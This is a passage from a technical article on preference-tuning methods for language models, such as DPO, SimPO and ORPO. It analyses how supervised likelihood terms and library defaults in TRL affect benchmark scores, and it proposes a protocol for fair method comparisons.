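Once $b$ has zero probability, DPO's loss allows any split of the probability between $a$ and $c$, while the supervised term puts all of it on $a$. The supervised term would do this even if $c$ were the best of the three responses.

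The theorem has the same limitation. It bounds how far the trained model can fall short of any other model whose responses the dataset covers well, and this bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs. It doesn't guarantee that the model will match better responses from outside the data. It also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the set of reward functions includes the true one.

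The $\eta$ in the theorem also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so in theory the supervised term should be weaker for larger datasets. In practice, Liu and colleagues selected a weight of 0.005 both for UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts, and for a mixture of about 7,000 pairs.

They trained a Mistral model on the larger dataset and a Gemma model on the smaller one, each with about 7 billion parameters, and kept all other settings the same for DPO and RPO. For the last row, GPT-4 compared the DPO and RPO models' responses to 150 held-out prompts.

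| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Head-to-head win rate | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |

RPO scored higher on every measure, but mostly by small margins. With 150 comparisons, the head-to-head rates have a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly above 50%. The largest difference was 3.7 points, in Mistral's raw AlpacaEval win rate. Gemma's two AlpacaEval scores hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also report improvements in mathematics, reasoning and coding.

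### What the 0.005 stands for

The weight of 0.005 is $\eta$, which the RPO formula multiplies by $\beta$. Liu and colleagues describe their implementation simply as adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss, so their code may use $\eta$ alone. It is also unconfirmed whether the code sums or averages the NLL. The table gives the initial relative weight under each reading, assuming the $\beta$ of 0.01 in TRL's recipe and a 200-token response.

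| Coefficient in the code | Summed NLL | Averaged NLL |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta\beta$, as in the formula | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| $\eta$ alone | 1 | 0.005 |

The readings differ by a factor of 20,000. The supervised term matches DPO's initial push on the chosen response only if the NLL is summed and weighted by $\eta$ alone. The training curves favour this reading because, in both series, the log-probability of chosen responses stayed notably higher under RPO than under DPO. A supervised term with at most 1% of DPO's strength would be unlikely to have that effect.

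### Chat scores against mathematics scores

*SimPO* reports a much larger effect from adding a supervised term to its own loss. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model choosing the preferred ones. The supervised term lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 12.3 points and recovered 8.4 points on GSM8K. The table also gives *SimPO*'s results for other losses on the same data.

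| Training | Supervised term | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| SimPO | No | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| SimPO + supervised term | Yes | 41.4% | 64.1% |
| DPO | No | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| KTO | No | 34.1% | 66.4% |
| RRHF | Yes | 37.9% | 58.7% |
| ORPO | Yes | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| CPO | Yes | 34.1% | 67.8% |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 33.9% | 68.2% |

Losses with a supervised term tend to preserve mathematical ability and do worse on chat. The SimPO paper attributes the preserved ability to the term. But KTO, which has no supervised term, shows almost the same pattern as CPO, which has one, and RRHF lost ten points on GSM8K despite having one. The scores might instead reflect how far each loss moved the model from its starting point, with a supervised term as one way to limit that movement.

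A lower learning rate also limits the movement. SimPO's developers tested this separately, using a different version of the GSM8K evaluation. All four rows below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and none of the runs included a supervised term. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
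| 4e-7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5e-7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1e-6 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Halving the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-7 recovered 93% of the drop in GSM8K score and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 9.1 points, while the supervised term recovered 64% of the drop and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.3 points. In this experiment, halving the learning rate protected the model's math ability better, although the two evaluations differ and the supervised term might have done better at another weight.

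The description of the SimPO test doesn't give the weight. With a $\beta$ of 10 and a target margin of 3, a weight of 1 on a 200-token response would have an initial relative weight of 0.1 if the code averaged the NLL over tokens, and 21 if it summed the NLL, as the formula does. A mild supervised term might have kept more of the chat score.

Some models don't need a supervised term to prevent a drop on GSM8K. In the SimPO experiments, training Gemma-2-9B-it without one raised its AlpacaEval score from 51.1% to 72.4% and its GSM8K score from 87.4% to 88.0%. The size of the drop also varies between experiments with the same model. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score by 1.3 points in the HyPO experiments, from 74.8% to 73.5%, but by 14 points in the SimPO experiments.

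### Likelihood and the quality of output

The chat results may mean that some fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is useful. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and Locatelli, 2024) compared likelihood with performance for DPO, IPO and similar methods. Models that gave responses a higher likelihood reproduced memorized facts better. A slightly lower likelihood tended to make output more diverse and help the model generalize to unfamiliar prompts.

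In SimPO, raising the target margin lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses and steadily improved the model's ranking of held-out pairs. The AlpacaEval win rate rose at first and then fell, so the model with the best win rate had neither the highest chosen likelihood nor the most accurate ranking.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that diversity has gone too far, both based on the model's $k$ most probable tokens at each step. One is a fall in entropy among these tokens, which means that probability is concentrating on fewer of them. The other is a fall in their combined probability, which means that more probability is going to unlikely tokens. Shi and colleagues found that both signs reliably indicated declining performance under several kinds of regularization.

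These measures describe the model's whole distribution over next tokens, so they can show changes that the chosen log-probability does not. A developer could use them to decide when to add a supervised term or stop training, instead of reacting to any fall in the chosen log-probability. However, likelihood is only correlated with quality, and the best likelihood for one task may be wrong for another.

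### Models that read images

In 2024, Weiyun Wang and colleagues introduced Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), the three-loss recipe in TRL's documentation, to improve reasoning with images. Its supervised term averages the NLL over tokens and has a weight of 1.0. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a 200-token response, the term's initial weight relative to the DPO and classifier losses together is 0.1, the same as in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments. According to the original paper, MPO raised InternVL2-8B's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, by 8.7 points to 67.0. That result and the $\beta$ of 0.1 are unconfirmed.

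Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, used a simpler version with only the DPO loss and a summed NLL. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct on MPO's original dataset, whose responses come mostly from other models, and set both $\beta$ and the supervised weight to 0.001. DPO's initial coefficient at this $\beta$ is only 0.0005, so the supervised term starts with a relative weight of 2.

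The training loss fell quickly, then slowly, then faster again. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model first adapted to the format of the new responses and only then learned from the preferences. A third approach, fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, gave the most stable training, the lowest final loss and the highest accuracy at ranking the pairs. These training measures don't show which model gave better answers.

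Yu and colleagues set the supervised weight to zero and $\beta$ to 0.5 for their main models. The model generated 32 responses to each prompt, and a second model scored them against a checklist written for that prompt. A chosen response had to get full marks on the essential items, with at most one partial mark. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning from 81.1 to 82.7.

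Yu and colleagues also found that the supervised term made results worse in most kinds of task, which they attribute to overfitting on easy examples. Counting was an exception. The original model often gave a total before counting the objects one by one, which made it less accurate, and the supervised term helped it learn the step-by-step order of the chosen responses. Yu and colleagues don't state the weight they used in this comparison, so a smaller one might have done less harm.

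They found that a $\beta$ of 0.5 worked best, and argue that this high value prevents the likelihood of chosen responses from falling by keeping the model close to the reference. It may therefore have made the supervised likelihood term less necessary.

### Recipes for released models

Developers of several large open models have published their preference-tuning settings. The settings in this subsection are unconfirmed, and readers should check them against the technical reports before using them.

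For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta used DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a supervised weight of 0.2. Meta described the supervised term as similar to the one Pang and colleagues used, which suggests an NLL averaged over tokens. Its initial relative weight would then be 0.02 for a 200-token response. A term this weak may have mattered more late in training, once the margins had grown. Meta said the term was meant to preserve the desired format and stop the chosen log-probability from falling. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because they occur in both responses and the loss would try to raise and lower their probability at the same time.

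NVIDIA used much smaller values for Nemotron-4 340B, also released in 2024, searching supervised weights from 0.00001 to 0.001 and $\beta$ from 0.0003 to 0.003. If the code summed the NLL, as NVIDIA's later library does by default, these combinations had initial relative weights from 0.007 to 6.7. The top of that range is higher than any relative weight in the HyPO sweep, although NVIDIA's largest supervised weight is a tenth of the smallest one in that sweep. NVIDIA added the term partly because the model being trained had not generated the responses, a case that Pang and colleagues had left open. In the next stage, Reward-aware Preference Optimization, NVIDIA kept the term with a weight of 0.00001.

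The Allen Institute for AI left the supervised term out of Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1. Tülu 3 uses DPO with log-ratios averaged over tokens and a $\beta$ of 5. For a 200-token response, this gives DPO an initial coefficient of 0.0125, a quarter of its usual value at a $\beta$ of 0.1. An averaged supervised term with a weight of 1 would have a weight of 0.4 relative to DPO, whatever the response length.

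Averaging the log-ratios doesn't always improve DPO. SimPO's developers found that it raised the adjusted AlpacaEval score from 15.1% to 21.0% for a Mistral model trained from the base version but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% for one trained from the instruction-tuned version. They attribute the difference to the data, because chosen and rejected responses differed strongly in length in the first dataset but had similar lengths in the second.

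Developers used these settings in large models, but the recipes also differ in data, starting model and learning rate, so comparing them doesn't show how much the supervised term contributed.

### The published weights compared

The table converts the weights to initial relative weights for a 200-token response. Entries with an asterisk are unconfirmed.

| Experiment | Supervised weight | $\beta$ | NLL | Initial relative weight | Effect of the term |
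|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 0.1 | Averaged | 0.1 | +11.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues, translation with DPO | 1 | 0.1 | Summed in the formula | 20 | Up to +2.7 points |
| Razin and colleagues, refusals, Llama | 0.1 | 0.1 | Probably summed | 2 | Prevented a drop in refusals |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, chat | 0.03 | Probably 0.01 | Averaged, by inference | 0.03 | +1.8 points adjusted, 0 raw |
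| Liu and colleagues, chat | 0.005 | 0.01 in TRL's recipe | Open | 0.00005 to 1 | +0.1 to +3.7 points |
| *SimPO*, chat and mathematics | Not given | 10 | Summed in the formula | Unknown | −12.3 on chat, +8.4 on GSM8K |
| MPO, reasoning with images | 1 | 0.1* | Averaged | 0.1 | No comparison without the term |
| Yu and colleagues, MPO's dataset | 0.001 | 0.001 | Summed | 2 | Uneven training |
| Llama 3 | 0.2* | 0.1* | Averaged* | 0.02* | No comparison without the term |
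| Nemotron-4 | 0.00001 to 0.001* | 0.0003 to 0.003* | Summed* | 0.007 to 6.7* | No comparison without the term |
| Tülu 3 | None* | 5* | None* | 0* | Does not apply |

Liu and colleagues' chat experiment may have used a stronger supervised term than Pang and colleagues' experiment, where the chosen responses were known to be correct. Pang and colleagues' weight of 1 gives the term a tenth of DPO's initial pull, while Liu and colleagues' 0.005 may give it the same pull as DPO. The relative weights therefore only partly support the pattern in the second column, where large weights seem to help when the chosen response is known to be correct and small ones seem to be enough for chat.

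The supervised term can help even when the chosen responses haven't been checked for correctness. In SimPO, it recovered much of the drop in GSM8K scores, although the training data were general instructions and only a reward model judged the responses. Checking the responses doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the term made results worse in most kinds of task for Yu and colleagues, who selected their chosen responses with detailed checklists.

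A better explanation may be how the chosen responses compare with what the model would produce without the term. On a mathematics problem, most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong, so staying close to it helps. The same is true of refusals, and of counting when the chosen responses avoid a recurring fault in the model's output. In chat, many different answers are good, and preference training may lead the model to better ones than the dataset contains. Keeping the model close to the chosen responses then limits that improvement, as would happen in Liu and colleagues' example if the unseen response were the best.

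This explanation would also account for why SimPO's supervised term preserved mathematical ability, if staying close to the model's own earlier responses also kept its earlier abilities. But it comes from comparing experiments with different models, data and losses. A proper test would train one model on checked mathematics and on chat, with the same range of relative weights for both. It should also tune the learning rate at each weight, because a lower learning rate alone preserved most of the mathematical ability in the SimPO experiments.

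## How default weights affect comparisons between methods

When a benchmark runs DPO, CPO, SimPO and ORPO at a library's defaults, the methods differ in their supervised weights as well as their preference losses. Part of any difference in scores may therefore come from how strongly each method trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.

### TRL's defaults side by side

The table assumes that both responses have 200 tokens and start with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token.

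| Method in TRL | Supervised setting | Initial relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, defaults | None | 0 |
| CPO, defaults | cpo_alpha = 1.0 | 0.1 if the NLL is averaged, 20 if summed |
| SimPO, Hugging Face's recipe | cpo_alpha = 0.0 | 0 |
| SimPO, same recipe but cpo_alpha left at its default | cpo_alpha = 1.0 | 0.50 |
| SimPO, only loss_type changed | cpo_alpha = 1.0 | 16 |
| ORPO, defaults | Built in, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 12.6 |

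Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* confirms CPO's default $\beta$ of 0.1 and default `cpo_alpha` of 1.0. It also states that DPO sums log-likelihoods while IPO averages them, which suggests that the preference term in CPO's default "sigmoid" loss is summed. The supervised term is less certain because the documentation describes the logged `nll_loss` as the mean NLL of the chosen responses, which could mean an average over tokens or over responses. The figure of 0.1 still needs to be checked against the code.

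The training log can show whether the trainer averages the likelihood loss over tokens or sums it. In the example, the chosen response has a summed log-probability of −200, and `rewards/chosen` starts at $\beta$ times that, or −20. The logged `nll_loss` starts at about 1 if the trainer averages and about 200 if it sums.

Changing the library can also change the comparison. The ms-swift documentation lists the same two defaults for CPO as TRL, but some ms-swift 2.x releases also add a supervised term to DPO by default, with a weight of 1. If both libraries average the NLL, CPO's relative weight starts at 0.1 in both, while DPO's starts at 0 in TRL and 0.1 in those ms-swift releases.

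### SimPO with a leftover supervised term

Selecting "simpo" in TRL and changing nothing else leaves CPO's supervised term on, initially at 16 times the strength of the preference loss. With the $\beta$ of 2.5 and target margin of 1.375 in Hugging Face's recipe, the supervised term is still initially 0.50 times as strong as the preference loss if cpo_alpha is left at its default.

AlphaPO replaces SimPO's log-probability reward with a differently shaped function of the probability. Selecting `"alphapo"` in TRL automatically sets `cpo_alpha`, the weight on the supervised term, to zero, but selecting `"simpo"` doesn't. A researcher who compares the two by changing only `loss_type` would therefore train SimPO with a supervised term and AlphaPO without one.

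The error from a default weight could be as large as the effect under study. The AlphaPO paper reports a relative improvement of about 7% to 10% over SimPO on two instruction-tuned models. In the SimPO test described earlier, adding a supervised term lowered the adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 score by a relative 23%.

That drop also changed SimPO's rank. Without the supervised term, SimPO scored 5.5 points higher than DPO and 15.6 points higher than ORPO. With it, SimPO scored 6.8 points lower than DPO and only 3.3 points higher than ORPO. A supervised term can therefore change a method's score by more than the usual gap between methods, but we can't predict the effect of TRL's default weight from these results because the weight in that test is unknown.

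### Taking the supervised term out of ORPO

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of the supervised term in ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning). Like ORPO, ASFT adds a loss based on odds to an NLL term, but it scores each response separately.

In the notation used for ORPO, ASFT's loss is

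$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\Big[\log \sigma(\log \text{odds}(y_w)) + \log \sigma(-\log \text{odds}(y_l))\Big]$$

Applying the logistic function to the log odds gives back $p$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log p_w - \lambda \log(1-p_l)$$

ASFT's preference loss thus contains an NLL of its own, and deleting the explicit supervised term only lowers the coefficient on $-\log p_w$ from $1+\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's loss equals ASFT's plus one more term:

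$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} + \lambda \log\big(p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big)$$

They conclude that the ORPO and ASFT preference losses both already include an NLL, which could make a separate supervised term redundant. The argument is stronger for ASFT, because ORPO's preference loss also contains a term that increasingly cancels the NLL as the rejected response becomes less likely. When both responses have a $p$ of 0.37, ORPO's preference loss has a coefficient of 0.79 on $\log p_w$ before multiplication by $\lambda$. If the rejected response falls to −4 nats per token ($p \approx 0.02$), that coefficient drops to 0.05, while ASFT's stays at 1.

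Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's chosen responses for one epoch. They then trained it on the preference pairs for another epoch, with and without each method's supervised term, at three learning rates. They also used both methods to train the base model in a single stage, as the methods' developers intended.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
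|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its supervised term | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO without it | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| ASFT from the base model | 14.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ASFT with its supervised term | 11.4% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ASFT without it | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

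Removing the supervised term raised ORPO's adjusted score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5.0. This brought ORPO from 10 points behind DPO to level with it on the adjusted score, although DPO stayed 2.2 points ahead on each of the other measures.

The learning rate may account for some of the gain. ORPO with its supervised term did best at 1e-6, the highest rate tried for models that had been through SFT. A higher rate, such as the 5e-6 in Hugging Face's ORPO recipe, might have narrowed the gap.

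ORPO's results also depend on $\lambda$. Of the values from 0.1 to 1.0 that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried in the single-stage runs, 1.0 worked best, especially after two epochs. At that setting, the initial relative weight is about 1.3, a tenth of its value at TRL's default of 0.1. A benchmark that uses TRL's default may therefore underrate ORPO on chat.

The table has no run of DPO with a supervised term, so it can't show whether DPO would lose as much. But in Pang and colleagues' mathematics results, adding the term to DPO raised accuracy.

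### Rankings after separate tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave ORPO and ASFT a $\beta$ that multiplies the log odds inside the logistic function. For ORPO, the preference loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}^{\beta} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \text{odds}(y_w) - \beta \log \text{odds}(y_l)\big)$$

A $\beta$ of 1 gives the original loss. With a smaller $\beta$, the gradient shrinks more slowly as the two responses separate. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning $\beta$ raised the adjusted AlpacaEval score by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. ORPO's gain was about a third of the gain from removing its supervised term, although the two experiments used different SFT data.

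This $\beta$ is easy to confuse with `beta` in TRL's ORPO trainer, which sets $\lambda$. The best $\beta$ for ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.5, with no supervised term. Setting `beta` to 0.5 in TRL would instead keep the supervised term, with an initial relative weight of 2.5, and leave the log odds unscaled.

The main comparison covered eight losses, none with an explicit supervised term. Training with each loss started from a model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a separate set of conversations. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B from the 2025 version of the paper. Its last row covers ASFT and three other losses that score each response separately.

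| Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 23.7% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 28.2% | 24.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 27.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 28.3% | 28.6% | 20.9% |
| Four losses that score responses separately | 20.8% to 23.2% | 16.3% to 19.0% | 13.5% to 17.3% |

The adjusted scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the first four losses are hard to tell apart on that measure. ORPO's lead of 4.9 points over DPO in the raw win rate is larger than its standard error of about 1.8 points.

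Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the main difference between methods is whether the loss compares the two responses directly or scores them separately. They suggest that separate scoring makes the model use part of its capacity on differences between prompts that don't help it rank the pair, such as some prompts having two good responses.

The results were much the same on mathematics with Qwen2.5-14B. Averaged over six benchmarks, DPO and ORPO both scored 32.8%, IPO 32.3% and SimPO 31.5%, while the four separate-scoring losses scored about 31%. Neither the DPO nor the ORPO run included a supervised term, so their preference losses alone performed about equally. Much of the difference between the two methods in other comparisons may therefore come from the supervised term, the starting model or the tuning.

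Even this study didn't tune every method equally. On Llama 3.1 8B, the planned grid for ORPO had six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, or 24 combinations, while the grid for SimPO had seven values of $\beta$ and one learning rate. On Qwen2.5, the grids included 13 values of $\beta$ for ORPO and six for DPO. More attempts give a method more chances to score high by luck, although SimPO did well with the smallest of these grids.

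### How the SimPO paper tuned its baselines

The SimPO paper, a common source of baseline scores, tuned the settings for each baseline. The search ranges in this subsection are unconfirmed. For every method, the paper tried learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6 and trained for one epoch with a batch size of 128. It varied the other settings as follows.

| Method | Values searched | Held fixed | Initial relative weights covered |
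|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | No supervised term | 0 |
| CPO | $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Supervised weight of 1.0 | 0.1 to 1 if averaged, 20 to 200 if summed |
| ORPO | $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | Supervised term always on | 0.6 to 12.6 |
| SimPO | $\beta$ and target margin | No supervised term | 0 |

The last column is calculated for the same 200-token pair as before. Tuning $\lambda$ in ORPO directly changes the balance between the supervised and preference terms. In CPO, the balance changed only as a side effect of tuning $\beta$, so the search could not tune $\beta$ and the supervised weight independently. Neither search included a run without the supervised term.

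The ORPO learning rates also went no higher than 1e-6, a fifth of the rate in Hugging Face's recipe. Such low rates suit a model that has already been through SFT. SimPO's developers did start ORPO from the same SFT model as the other methods, and they reported that this worked better than starting from the base model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the opposite by a small margin, with adjusted scores of 13.4% after SFT and 14.8% from the base model. The results may differ because of the SFT data. SimPO's developers used UltraChat for SFT, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same chosen responses that they then used to train ORPO.

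The paper compares tuned versions of the published methods, which is useful to someone choosing between them as they stand. It separates the preference loss from the supervised term only in the one test that added the term to SimPO, so it supports a narrower claim than "SimPO's preference loss is better than ORPO's or CPO's".

Researchers measured how scores changed when they added the supervised term to SimPO or DPO, or removed it from ORPO and ASFT. The relative weights for TRL's defaults come from the formulas. No experiment described so far ran the same methods both at library defaults and with matched supervised weights, so any estimate of how much the defaults distort a ranking is an inference.

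### Earlier SFT, unequal imitation and changing options

A comparison also depends on whether the model was trained on the chosen responses before preference training. If an SFT stage already used them, a supervised term in the next stage trains on them again and may add little to quality, even though, by Rafailov and colleagues' argument, their likelihood is then especially likely to fall without the term. If the SFT stage used other data, the chosen responses are new to the model, and a method with the term gets supervised training on them that DPO doesn't.

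The amount of SFT data also affects comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat before preference training. Raising the share from 3% to 5% more than doubled the final adjusted AlpacaEval score, and most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5% to 10% of the data. Below that range, a small difference in SFT data could affect the score more than the choice between two preference losses. In Saeidi and colleagues' experiments, doubling the SFT data brought DPO close to a method that had seemed far better.

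Methods trained for the same number of epochs can differ in how much they train the model to imitate the chosen responses. One epoch of ORPO trains the model to imitate every chosen response once, while an epoch of DPO includes no imitation. Adding a separate SFT epoch before DPO makes the amount of imitation equal but requires more computation. If all responses have the same length, one SFT epoch followed by one DPO epoch trains on three responses per pair, and the reference model must also process two. ORPO trains on two responses per pair in one epoch, or four in two epochs. Gorbatovski and colleagues allowed the single-stage methods either one or two epochs to keep the budgets similar.

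Hugging Face's published recipes reproduce each paper's own set-up, so following them doesn't solve the problem. The DPO row below shows the trainer's defaults for comparison.

| Method | Learning rate | Epochs | Passes that imitate each chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, defaults | 1e-6 | 3 | 0 |
| CPO | 1e-4 | 1 | 1 |
| SimPO | 1e-6 | 1 | 0 |
| ORPO | 5e-6 | 5 | 5 |

The CPO recipe's learning rate is 100 times the default in CPOConfig. The recipe's rate comes from a translation experiment that trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually works with higher rates, so it may be far too high for training a whole model. The default rate may be far too low for a benchmark that uses CPO to train only added parameters.

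Two results with the same label may not be comparable if they come from different library versions. TRL changed the formula behind rpo_alpha, so a "DPO + NLL, alpha = 0.1" score from version 0.9.4 and one from version 0.10.1 come from training with supervised terms that differ by a factor of 100.

TRL's defaults could change again. Since version 1.0, Hugging Face has promised stability for the library's main trainers, including DPO, but the promise doesn't cover ORPO and CPO, which are in an experimental part of the library. Hugging Face acknowledges that changing a default in TRL can immediately affect projects built on it, such as Unsloth and Axolotl. Benchmark results from these projects therefore need to include the TRL version as well as the project's own.

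### A protocol for comparing methods

In a fair comparison, researchers start every method from the same checkpoint and describe the data used to train it. Ideally, they would run the comparison twice, once from a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses and once from a model fine-tuned on other data. The first run shows what the supervised term adds after the model has learned to imitate the chosen responses. The second also includes the benefit of training on those responses for the first time.

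For each run, the report should include these details:

- the library and version, including TRL's version if another project runs on top of it
- the supervised weight and the formula it belongs to, with $\beta$ or $\lambda$
- whether the code sums the NLL, averages it per response or averages it over the batch
- which tokens the NLL covers, and the maximum length
- the average length of the chosen responses

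With this information, readers can calculate the relative weight themselves.

A comparison should run every method with and without the supervised term, to separate the effect of the preference loss from the effect of imitation. A benchmark that uses default weights mixes the two. In TRL, the user can turn the term off by setting the weight on "sft" to zero in the DPO trainer or `cpo_alpha` to zero in the CPO trainer. The ORPO trainer appears to have no such switch. Setting its `beta` to 1,000 lowers the supervised term's initial relative weight to about 0.001, but it also makes the gradients so large that clipping affects most steps, so changing the code to remove the NLL is cleaner.

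Researchers should try several weights in the runs that include the term. The same option value wouldn't give every method the same balance, so it is better to choose target relative weights and convert them to each method's option value. The next table shows these conversions for 200-token responses with equal likelihoods and the NLL averaged over each response. DPO and CPO use a $\beta$ of 0.1, and SimPO uses Hugging Face's recipe.

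| Initial relative weight | DPO, weight on "sft" | CPO, cpo_alpha | SimPO, cpo_alpha | ORPO, $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.126 |

The balance is equal only at the start of training, because each preference loss fades at its own rate. The conversion also has to change whenever $\beta$ does. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result on Llama 3.1 8B with a $\beta$ of 0.003. At that value, a weight of 1 on "sft" starts with a relative weight of 3.3 instead of 0.1. A search over $\beta$ with a fixed supervised weight would therefore also change the supervised term's relative weight.

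Each method should get the same number of training runs, and the search should extend further if the best value is at the edge of its range. Three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and four supervised settings, including zero, make 36 runs per method. Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, so 36 similar runs would take 36 to 72 GPU-days. A team without that much compute could draw the same smaller number of random combinations for every method. Either way, the team should choose settings using validation prompts that are separate from the benchmark it reports. The final tests should include both chat and problems with checkable answers, because the supervised term moved scores on the two in opposite directions in the SimPO experiments.

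Finally, researchers should plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, both summed and averaged over tokens, for the training pairs and for held-out pairs. The preference loss is a poor substitute for these plots, since Kruzhilov found that DPO runs with almost identical loss curves can differ several-fold in their KL divergence from the reference model. The plots will also show when two methods get similar benchmark scores but only one raises the likelihood of the chosen responses.
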